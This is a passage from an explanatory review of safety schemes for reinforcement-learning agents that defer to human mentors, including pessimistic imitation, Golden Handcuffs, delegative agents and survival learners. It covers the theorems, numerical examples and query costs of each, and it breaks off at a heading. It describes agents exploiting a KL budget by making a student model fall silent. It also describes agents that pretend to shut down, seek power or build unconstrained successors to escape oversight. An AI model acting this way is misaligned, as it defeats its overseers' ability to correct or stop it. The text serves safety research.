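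The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence uses so few tokens that many of these rewards fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, and staying silent afterwards used very little more. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more empty replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or force the student's replies to be empty, but the agent still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

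With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model would do only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to lines such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned from.

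Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts in pairs and chose the base model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time. The researchers also doubled the episode length while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the budget per token. The 20-nat agent was then silent more often, and the 10-nat agent about as often as before. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

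The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a base model into a simple pattern that people would rarely produce, while incurring little penalty. Cohen and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator. Language models tend to repeat patterns already in the text, which may partly explain why continued silence incurs so little penalty.

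### Using the lowest probability as the base

The proposed fix is to measure divergence from the lowest probabilities that the 2022 imitator's plausible models assign. An extra model can raise an action's probability in an average but never in a minimum, so the copies that switch to reward-seeking after E can no longer make reward-seeking permissible for the agent.

In the valve example, suppose that models A and B have equal weight and that A is correct. A Bayesian average gives opening the valve a probability of 0.25, so a policy of always opening it has an estimated divergence of 1.4 nats from the operator. The true divergence is 2.3 nats. Using the lower of the two models' probabilities, 0.1, gives the correct value. As long as the true model is in the alpha set, using the lowest probability in the set never underestimates the divergence, so any policy that meets the budget by this estimate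 also meets it when measured against the real demonstrator.

The lowest probabilities in that example add up to only 0.7, so an agent that must choose an action itself incurs a penalty of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, at that step. If the models disagree completely, the penalty is infinite for every action. The agent therefore has to be able to decline to act, and Cohen and colleagues recommend that it ask a human demonstrator for help when it declines.

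The repair makes the penalty only as strong as it would be with a perfect copy of the demonstrator. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent could still cause, on every run, a disaster that the demonstrator would cause once in 22,000 runs. Cohen and colleagues could not test the repair, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently for a large model.

Staying close to a human also limits what the agent can achieve. A commenter under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong post about the paper, objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. A commenter in the same discussion adds that one could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level, but say they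 have no plan for reaching the highest levels.

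## Making novelty costly by widening the range of possible rewards

The pessimistic agent and the imitator both build a set of plausible models and act on the lowest prediction in it. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent instead averages over all its world models, as an ordinary Bayesian agent would. It is cautious because its prior has been changed to include models that predict a reward far worse than any the real environment gives.

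### One very bad reward

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world models can also predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. "Golden handcuffs" are pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave. Similarly, an agent that already receives good rewards can gain little from a new scheme, because no reward exceeds 1, but as far as it knows, it could lose a great deal.

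Suppose L is 999 and the agent in the chemical plant earns 0.6 per step with the valve shut. It assigns a 99.9% probability to earning 0.9 per step if it opens the valve, and a 0.1% probability to earning −999 per step. The expected reward per step from opening the valve is 0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 999, or about −0.1, so the agent leaves it shut. If the worst possible reward were 0, the expected reward would be about 0.9 and the agent would open the valve.

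In the committee example, averaging hid the warning of the one member who was right. A warning that the reward could be −L is much harder to hide, because a model with a weight of one in a thousand can lower the average by L/1,000.

The possibility of a terrible reward, −L, steers the agent towards familiar actions only if they seem less likely to cause it than unfamiliar ones. Experience makes them seem safer, because each ordinary reward lowers the probability of the models that predicted −L in that situation. But a model that predicts −L only after the valve opens loses no probability while the valve stays shut, so opening it still seems risky.

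### Two reasons to hand over control

The agent has one or more mentors. It normally follows its optimising policy, which takes the action with the highest expected value. A mentor acts instead in two cases:

1. The highest expected value that the agent can find is −1 or below.
2. A random mentor turn has begun. At step t, if no turn is under way, one begins with probability t^(−1/3). The agent picks a mentor at random, who then acts for about ln t ÷ (6 × (1 − gamma)) steps, where gamma is the discount factor.

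The first case is a safety alarm. Ebtekar and Cohen scale values so that a constant reward of r has a value of r. The true rewards are never negative, so a value of −1 can only come from a disaster that the agent imagines. If the agent otherwise expected the maximum reward, it would defer once it assigned a probability of at least 2/(L + 1) to receiving −L forever, which is 0.2% when L is 999.

The mentor's random turns let the agent learn. An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it might never find out that the mentor's way of running the plant earns more reward. During the mentor's turns, the agent sees what the mentor's actions lead to, and its optimising policy can use those actions later.

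### How simple a moment is to describe

The safety theorem needs a measure of how new a situation is. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced in *Universal probability-free prediction* as part of a formalization of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. In this formalization, a law of nature is a list of the histories that would refute it, and no history can refute the same law twice. For example, "the valve never opens" is a law that is refuted the first time the valve opens.

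*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) explains the measure using directions to an exit on a long road. An instruction like "Take exit 5,417" needs more digits the further away the exit is. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is short however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because a driver at that exit hasn't seen the bridge yet.

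For an agent, the road is its interaction history h. A program reads the history piece by piece and has to halt at exactly the right moment without looking ahead. The stopping complexity is

K_stop(h) = length in bits of the shortest program that halts exactly at the end of h

The theorem uses a related quantity, the stopping probability, which counts every such program and gives short ones more weight:

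M_stop(h) = sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that halt exactly at the end of h

M_stop is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt at a given moment. If a 30-bit program can recognise when the valve first opens, then M_stop at that moment is at least 2^(−30), or about one in a billion.

Few moments in a history can be simple in this sense. A program halts at most once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to at most 1. At most 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or higher. Andreev and colleagues prove a similar limit for a slightly different version of the measure: fewer than 2^n moments can have a complexity below n.

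### Why a simple new event sets off the alarm

Under the safety theorem, there is a constant C such that the optimising policy never acts when M_stop(h) is at least C/(L + 1). It also never takes an action that would raise the stopping probability to that level.

The prior is the one in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Roughly speaking, it covers every environment that a program can simulate, and each extra bit in an environment's program halves that environment's weight. The proof has four steps.

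1. Take any program that halts at the present moment, and any world model that fits the history. Combine them into a new model that copies the old one until the program halts and then gives a reward of −L forever. Combining them takes a fixed number of extra bits, b.
2. Until now, this copy has made the same predictions as the original, so the data have not counted against it. If the halting program has n bits, the copy has about 2^(−n−b) times the original's weight.
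3. Add up the copies for every model and every halting program. The agent must give a probability of at least 2^(−b) × M_stop(h) to receiving −L from now on.
4. If that happens, the value is −L, and otherwise it is at most 1. The expected value is therefore at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2^(−b) × M_stop(h). This is −1 or less once M_stop(h) reaches 2^(b+1)/(L + 1), so C is 2^(b+1).

The same calculation works if the history includes the action the agent is about to take. An action that completed a simple new event would have a value of −1 or less. Since the optimising policy acts only when its best action is worth more than −1, it never chooses such an action.

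These copies resemble the rival models of the pessimistic agent, but that agent's proof relies on a single rival, which unlucky data can push out of the beta set. Here every model has copies, and together the copies hold at least a fixed share of the posterior, whichever models fit the data best. The theorem therefore has no delta and doesn't depend on the true environment's prior weight.

Corollary 6 restates the result for events. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can always tell whether the event E has just happened. If

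L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising policy never triggers E until a mentor has done so. This C is another constant, which depends on the programming language used to measure length but not on E. As with the pessimistic agent, the designer doesn't need to know what E is, only how long a description to allow for.

The corollary also covers repeated events. If the optimising policy causes the n-th occurrence of E, then n × log²(n + 1), with logarithms to base 2, must be greater than L ÷ 2^(K(E) + C). When L is a thousand times the minimum for E, n must be at least 37, so a mentor would have to open the valve 36 times before the optimising policy could open it once, even if every opening went well.

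The environment can also cause an event, for example when a sensor first reports a gas leak. If E is simple enough, the agent hands control to the mentor at once. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down.

### How well the agent performs

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step, the shortfall is the extra value that this mentor would earn by taking over from the agent's current situation, or zero if the mentor would earn no more. Let w(mu) be the prior weight of the true environment, and let epsilon be the smallest probability with which the agent picks any of the mentors in the comparison. Over the first T steps, the squared shortfalls have an expected total of at most

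T^(2/3) × [ln T ÷ (4 × (1 − gamma)) + 6(L + 1)² + 4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w(mu)) ÷ epsilon²]

plus two terms that grow more slowly with T. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average squared shortfall shrinks towards zero. Unlike the safety theorem, this result needs realisability, and it also assumes that the true rewards are never negative.

Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that they knew of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own policy. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound can hold even in environments with traps because, as in the 2020 results, the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. If a mentor's turn ends in a trap, the loss does not count against the agent.

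Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often the safety alarm goes off. The expected number of steps at which the agent's value is −1 or less is at most

L × ln(1/w(mu)) ÷ (1 − gamma)

however long the agent runs. The proof uses the fact that the alarm requires the agent to give some probability to negative rewards. These never arrive, so the true environment predicts the data better than the agent's average does. But the average always includes the true environment with its prior weight, which limits how much worse its predictions can be in total. A finite number of false alarms is enough to use up that allowance.

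### What a large L costs

The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description. If C is ignored, an event with a 30-bit description needs an L of 2^30, or about a billion. Thirty bits is less than four letters of ordinary text, although a programming language with useful built-in concepts could express more in 30 bits.

With L at a billion, the capability theorem gives no useful bound for an extremely long time. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total over T steps can't exceed T, and a bound above T is useless. The term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3) alone stays above T until T reaches about 3 × 10^56. Each further bit in the event's description multiplies this threshold by 64. Even for a ten-bit event, where L is 1,024, the threshold is about 2.5 × 10^20 steps. The agent might perform well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

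The limit on alarms is also loose. With L = 1 billion, gamma = 0.99 and w(mu) = 0.01, it allows about 500 billion alarms. Corollary 6 also implies a minimum wait before the optimising policy can act, because "the agent has just acted" is an event and step n is its n-th occurrence. If describing this event took no bits, the policy could not act until about step 2.4 million. Each bit needed to describe it cuts the wait by almost half. At one step per second, 2.4 million steps take about four weeks, which might be acceptable for a plant that will run for decades.

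The random turns take up much more of the mentor's time. With gamma at 0.99, the stated schedule gives these figures, leaving out any safety alarms:

| Step | Chance that a turn begins | Length of a turn | Share of steps on which a mentor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 461 steps | 4% |

At one step per second, a mentor would still be in charge about a quarter of the time after 32 years, or about 1 billion steps. An agent that plans further ahead needs longer turns, so with gamma at 0.999, the mentor would be in charge 78% of the time at that point.

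A designer could shorten the turns or make them rarer without weakening the safety theorem, which restricts only the optimising policy, but the agent would learn more slowly and the stated performance bound would no longer hold. Lowering L does weaken the theorem, because the guarantee then covers fewer events. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether any setting is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

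### Compared with the pessimistic agent

| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a plan | Lowest value in the beta set | Average over all models, some of which predict −L |
| Setting for caution | Beta | L |
| Defers when | Its value is 0, or a sampled mentor model looks much better | Its value is −1 or less, or a random turn begins |
| Events covered | Those that a program can check quickly | Those that a short program can check, however slowly |
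| Safety guarantee | Holds with high probability | Always holds if L is large enough |
| Performance guarantee | Matches the mentor in the long run | Limits the total squared shortfall after T steps |

The newer Golden Handcuffs agent is simpler because it needs no posterior over mentor models and no separate worst-case calculation. It also works with less extreme probabilities. For a 30-bit event, a prior weight of 0.01 on the true model, and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the 2020 theorem would require 1 − beta to be at most about 5 × 10^(−13). The Golden Handcuffs agent reacts to probabilities of around 2 × 10^(−9), and its guarantee does not carry the 5% chance of failure.

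The 2020 agent times its requests for help better, because they depend on whether the mentor seems to have something to teach, whereas the random turns follow a fixed schedule even if the agent already knows everything its mentors do.

### Limits that Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge

No computer can run the agent as defined, because the prior covers every program and no procedure can always determine whether the expected value is −1 or less. Ebtekar and Cohen say the time and memory limits from the 2020 paper could be used here too, but the agent would still be very slow. They see more hope in neural networks, because some recent research suggests that they succeed by approximating the same kind of prior. Ebtekar and Hutter now work with Cole Wyeth at AIXI Labs, a London nonprofit that plans to adapt the strongest ideas from this theory to agents built on language models.

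An approximation might lose the guarantee, as Suwandi (2026) explains in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. Training makes a predictor accurate on average over the situations in its training data. The remaining errors can concentrate in environments that are rare under the prior, or on actions that the data seldom include. An agent that plans with the predictor will tend to choose actions whose value the predictor overestimates.

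The safety alarm is especially vulnerable to such errors because it depends on very small probabilities. Suppose L is a billion and the ideal predictor assigns a probability of 2 in a billion to receiving −L forever, which is just enough to set off the alarm. If a trained predictor assigns a tenth of that probability, the expected value is 0.8 and the agent carries on. The error increases the predictor's expected training loss on that forecast by only about 4 billionths of a bit, which is too small to detect in an ordinary training run.

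Suwandi works out how large a margin the predicted value needs for the approximate agent to make the same deferral decision as the ideal one. In one counterexample, the two agents defer at the same moments, but this does not ensure that the approximate agent avoids the harmful event, because deferral decisions don't determine what an agent does when it keeps control. The example doesn't contradict the original theorem, which is about the exact average.

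Like the pessimistic agent, this agent blocks good novelty along with bad. As a remedy, Ebtekar and Cohen suggest more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided someone can verify that these mentors are safe. It remains an open question how feasible it is for mentors never to cause the bad event, even in situations that the agent or another mentor has created.

The optimising policy plans as if no mentor will ever take over. Some older proposals for a shutdown button similarly had the agent plan as if nobody would ever press the button, so that it had no reason to protect it. Such an agent may learn that its operators would scrap it if the button failed. It might then pretend to shut down when they press the button, and seek power to make itself less vulnerable. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their agent to be more robust because its own falling expectations trigger the handover to a mentor,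 who can redirect the agent or shut it down if something unexpected goes wrong.

This helps only if the mentor still controls what matters. The agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If a short enough program could recognise the action that creates such a successor, the safety theorem would prevent the optimising policy from being the first to take it. But an agent can create a successor in many ways, such as by hiring a programmer or copying files, and a program that recognised them all might be far longer than 30 bits.

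## What deference costs in lost reward and mentor queries

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with its best mentor, and the standard for the pessimistic agent and the imitator is similar. If the environment may contain traps, no agent without help can guarantee that it will come close to the best possible policy, so a mentor is a reasonable benchmark even though it may be mediocre.

### Why no agent can promise to match the best policy

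Kosoy's trap example is like a corridor with two doors. Behind one door the agent will receive a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it will receive 0. The agent can't tell which door is which before it chooses, and the door it goes through locks behind it.

Over 1,000 steps, an agent that opens the left door with probability p loses about 1,000 × (1 − p) on average if the left door is the good one, and 1,000 × p if the right door is. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is 500 or more. An agent that never opens a door also loses 500 if the corridor gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Doubling the number of steps doubles all these losses, so regret grows in proportion to time. Cohen and Hutter therefore state that regret bounds are impossible in general environments.

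A prior doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 99% sure the left door is the good one should open it, and its expected regret under its own prior will be small. But if the right door is the good one, the agent loses all the reward it could have earned.

Long-run success is a weaker standard that judges an agent only from its current situation, but requiring an agent to meet it in every computable environment is still ruinous. Cohen and colleagues proved in their paper on curiosity that such an agent has to keep trying everything.

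Suppose an agent gives up on a plan after 50 tries. The plan can be anything a program could carry out, such as opening a valve and leaving it open for ten steps. Nothing the agent has seen rules out an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 51st try and then gives the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to make the 51st try. The same argument applies to the 52nd try, and to every other plan the agent keeps having the chance to carry out.

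This model predicts very high reward where the pessimistic agent's rival model predicts very low reward, so it drives the agent towards new events instead of away from them. The proof assumes that no agent can keep getting close to the maximum reward forever in the real environment, because an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

An agent that repeatedly tries a plan with a 1% chance of destroying it has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries. With probability 1, then, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left with no real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent with ordinary freedom of action in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight. It seemed unlikely, but without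 trying it, the child couldn't rule out missing a huge opportunity.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can avoid this fate if it stops exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always pays 0.5. Another has a prior probability of 1/2 of paying 0 forever, and otherwise pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then not worth the reward the agent would give up, so it may never discover that the action began to pay at step 101.

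Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the long run its value at least matches the mentor's. In a simple simulated environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

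### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy still measures the agent against the best possible policy, but avoids the impossibility by adding an advisor. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows how much reward each state gives. The agent starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor chooses actions.

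The advisor has to be "sane" in every state. This means that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability above some minimum, epsilon. The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, and find the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take the action. Otherwise, delegate.
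3. Update the weights, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a cut-off.

The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. In the corridor, the advisor opens the left door under one hypothesis and the right door under the other. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates. Once the advisor opens a door, only one hypothesis is left, and the agent has avoided the trap with one query.

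Discarding hypotheses could remove the true one. With N hypotheses, the true one starts with a weight of 1/N, and the chance that its weight ever falls below a cut-off eta is at most eta × N. This follows from the same theorem that protects the later agents' plausible sets. With ten hypotheses and a cut-off of 0.005, the chance is at most 5%. Kosoy's regret bound therefore includes a term proportional to eta × N.

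With the best choice of cut-off and interval length, the bound on the share of reward lost is

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/epsilon + number of actions) × (b + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − gamma)^(1/4)

where C is a constant, gamma is the discount factor, and b measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The agent's planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − gamma) steps. Total regret therefore grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations grows only as the horizon to the power 1/4.

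The constants matter a lot, however. With ten hypotheses, two actions, an epsilon of 0.1 and b = 1, the expression in square brackets contributes a factor of about 86. Even if C is only 1, the bound doesn't rule out losing all the reward until the horizon exceeds about 55 million steps. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies this horizon by more than 64. The agent must also know its horizon in advance, because the cut-off and the interval length depend on it.

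In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can become far better than its advisor. For example, in a task with 20 steps, each in a different state, an advisor that picks the best action 10% of the time and a harmless one otherwise would get all 20 right about once in 10^20 attempts. The agent only needs to learn that the advisor might take each of the 20 best actions, and can then combine them itself.

### Maximising the chance of survival

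Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference in their 2024 paper because they doubt that an agent could compute a posterior in a complex environment. At each step, their agent sees an input, such as pressure and temperature readings, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet.

The agent tries to maximise the product of its per-step payoffs, which is its chance of surviving the whole run. If it has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's, and the aim is for this difference to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. The usual aim, sublinear regret, would allow any number of catastrophes as long as they became rarer.

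The agent never observes the payoffs, since people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually be a good guide to a 3.1 mm spot.

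This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, if the number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the run, the worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the agent choose in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, with L equal to 1 and the inputs spread evenly. The agent never queries the mentor in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there and picks the risky action about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but after about 450,000 of them the agent's chance of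 survival is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One of the two measures of simplicity that Plaut and colleagues use is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules of the form "open the valve if the pressure is above some level" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule opens the valve at the lower of two pressures and keeps it shut at the higher. A class with a finite VC dimension is simple enough to learn if the inputs are random and not too concentrated in one place.

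When an adversary can choose the inputs, Plaut and colleagues require a finite Littlestone dimension, roughly the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. The valve rule does not meet this requirement when the pressure can take any value in a range, because the adversary can keep choosing pressures close to the unknown level.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but to keep each mistake small, it asks for help if the mentor has never demonstrated the proposed action for a nearby input. It also makes some queries at random.

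When inputs have n dimensions and the agent runs for T steps, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one dimension and a million steps, that is about 100,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so the comparison leaves out whether the mentor would have reached better situations. In the 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues, the agent and the mentor start from the same state and act separately, and regret is the difference in their total rewards. If the mentor would have chosen the good door and the agent chooses the bad one, the agent's regret includes the difference in reward at every later step.

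The proof splits this regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. If the agent's actions change the next state in nearly the same way as the mentor's would, the two will probably reach similar states. Plaut and colleagues treat a departure from the mentor's path as a "catastrophe" in the 2024 sense, so they can reuse an improved version of that result. If the total survival regret over a million steps is 0.03, the lost reward is then at most about 30,000, because a departure reduces the reward by at most 1 at each remaining step.

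Regret and queries both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This is slower than T, but only barely when n is large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a query is as follows:

| Dimensions | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps | Steps needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% | 10^8 |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 10^404 |

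The agent asks so often because it starts with no knowledge and needs a demonstration near every situation it might meet. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting demonstrations beforehand could help a great deal. Their algorithm also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Nobody knows how to do this reliably.

Neither of these algorithms is Bayesian. The weights on candidate policies resemble a posterior, but the 2025 version cuts a policy's weight by about 63% for each wrong prediction before rescaling. The guarantee requires no prior over worlds, though it does require the mentor's policy to belong to the known class, which is also a form of realisability. Kosoy's agent is Bayesian, as are Mentee and the later agents of Cohen and coauthors.

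### The schemes compared

In this table, w is the prior weight of the true model, which for the imitator is the true model of the demonstrator. An asymptotic guarantee applies only in the long run, while a finite one gives a bound for a stated length or horizon.

| Scheme | Environments | Compared with | Guarantee | Growth of queries | Dependence on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative agent (2019) | Finite states and actions, N hypotheses | Best possible policy | Finite | Horizon^(1/4) | Equal weights; regret bound grows slightly faster than N^1.5 |
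| Mentee (2020) | Any that a program can compute | Mentor, from the current situation | Asymptotic | Probability goes to 0 | w above zero, for both the environment and the mentor |
| Pessimistic agent (2020) | Any in a countable class | Mentor, from the current situation | Asymptotic for reward, high probability for safety | Probability goes to 0 | A smaller w requires a beta closer to 1 |
| Imitator (2022) | Any | Demonstrator's behaviour | Finite | At most t^(2/3) | Query bound grows as about (1/w)^(4/3) |
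| Survival learner (2024) | Inputs with n dimensions | Mentor's chance of survival | Finite | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | No prior |
| Harm guardrail (2024) | Any in a countable class | None; it limits harm only | Finite, with high probability | No mentor | A smaller w requires a smaller alpha |
| Irreversible extension (2025) | Infinitely many states, n dimensions | Mentor, from the start | Finite | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | No prior |
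| Golden Handcuffs (2026) | Any that a program can simulate | Best mentor, from the current situation | Finite for reward, certain for safety | T^(2/3) × log T, plus a limited number of alarms | Regret bound grows with ln(1/w); safety doesn't depend on w |

The Bayesian agents' query rates don't get worse as the number of dimensions rises, but this relies on the assumption that the true model is already on the agent's list, and on computations that are usually infeasible. The growth rates leave out constants, which are enormous for the imitator and Golden Handcuffs, so a lower exponent in the table doesn't mean fewer queries in a run of practical length.

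### What a query costs in practice

In these theorems, a query takes one step, but a person might need much longer to answer it. Suppose an agent acts once per second for a million steps, or about 278 hours, and queries on 3.2% of them. If each of the 32,000 queries takes the operator 30 seconds, answering them all takes about 267 hours, so the operator is busy for nearly the whole run even though the agent handles almost 97% of the steps alone.

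The environment may also change before the mentor answers. If the pressure in a chemical plant is rising, an answer that arrives after 30 seconds may be correct for a situation that no longer exists. The designer could make each step longer, but the agent would then react more slowly to everything. The agent could also ask before a situation becomes urgent, but it would then have to ask about many situations that would have turned out harmless.

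The number of separate interruptions matters as well as the number of queries. The imitation paper by Cohen and colleagues describes a 2021 method by Hoque and colleagues in which the agent starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. Grouping queries this way leads to more queries in total but fewer interruptions. The mentor turns in Golden Handcuffs have a similar advantage because each lasts hundreds of steps.

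Supervision can still take a lot of staff time when the query rate falls. A mentor has to be available and stay familiar with the task even if the agent asks only once a week. A company might also run many agents at once. If a thousand agents each query on 0.1% of their steps, the mentors receive an average of one query each time all the agents take a step.

For these reasons, Plaut and colleagues recommend the approach mainly for high-stakes work where people already supervise machines, such as surgery with a doctor standing by. Another way to save human time is to train a replacement for the supervisor. Ebtekar and Cohen cite a 2018 scheme by Saunders and colleagues in which a person at first blocks catastrophic actions, and an AI overseer trained on those interventions later takes over. The person then no longer has to supervise, but safety depends on whether the AI overseer can detect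 dangers that the person never had to block.

### When the mentor is out of their depth

A human operator might run the plant safely for years because they never let the tanks get nearly full. An agent that has learned to run them nearly full could hand over control just as a pump fails. The operator has never faced this situation and may not know a safe action.

Kosoy's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the advisor is sane in every state, including states that only the agent would create. The 2025 result of Plaut and colleagues addresses the problem more directly by limiting how far the agent's states are likely to differ from those the mentor would have reached. An agent that mostly stays close to the mentor's states will seldom ask about a situation unfamiliar to the mentor. This protection is weak in high dimensions, where the bound shrinks very slowly.

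Some schemes ask the mentor to veto dangerous actions instead of choosing safe ones. In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues consider this better than their own method if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they expect that in many complex environments a person would avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. That person might not notice anything wrong if an agent carried one out.

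A mentor who is less able than the agent can weaken some guarantees. Kosoy's agent can learn from a weak advisor as long as the advisor is safe and sometimes picks the best action. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues are only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor, so the guarantee is nearly useless if the mentor is poor. An agent can have low regret and still cause a catastrophe if the mentor would almost certainly cause one eventually. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, it may be better not to use AI for it.

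The pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs also defer when a situation looks too new, whether or not the mentor understands it better. An agent that has become more skilled than its mentor at routine work would still hand over the strangest situations, where a lack of skill may do the most harm. This is reasonable if the mentor at least knows how to stop safely, but in some settings, such as an aircraft in flight, there may be no safe way to stop.

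### Acting cautiously without a mentor

A capable mentor may be too expensive or unavailable at scale, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain from acting but has no mentor to ask. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs but behaves unpredictably on others. It experiments only when it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, which in effect limits its experiments to inputs that aren't too unfamiliar.

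If the inputs are independent draws from one source, the agent's regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than time. But the bound again gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. If every input is far from anything familiar, sublinear regret is impossible because the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would earn reward. Abstaining must also be safe, as it is when a program declines to recommend a treatment but not when a car stops steering.

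An agent without a mentor can also assume the worst. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a bandit with two arms, one of which may be a trap. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a single probability that the world is the risky kind. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the arm with the best worst-case value, without committing to one probability.

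The experiments vary both the true probability of a risky world and the Bayesian agent's prior. With a misspecified prior, the Bayesian agent could fail badly, and adding Thompson sampling reduced its regret only slightly. But when the world was fairly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret than the ordinary agents, because it kept guarding against a trap that was rarely present. A mentor who knew which kind of world it was could have prevented that loss with a single answer.

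## What the guarantees assume about the prior

The ordinary Bayesian agent in that two-armed bandit could fail badly when its prior was wrong, and most of the cautious schemes depend on their priors too. The guardrail, the pessimistic agent and the imitator all require the true model to have a prior weight above zero, and to set alpha or beta, the designer has to know roughly how large that weight is. Cohen and colleagues recommend an alpha a few orders of magnitude below the true demonstrator's prior weight, but say they have no general guidance for estimating that weight. They also concede that in many settings no computational model will match the real demonstrator exactly.

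### When the list leaves out the truth

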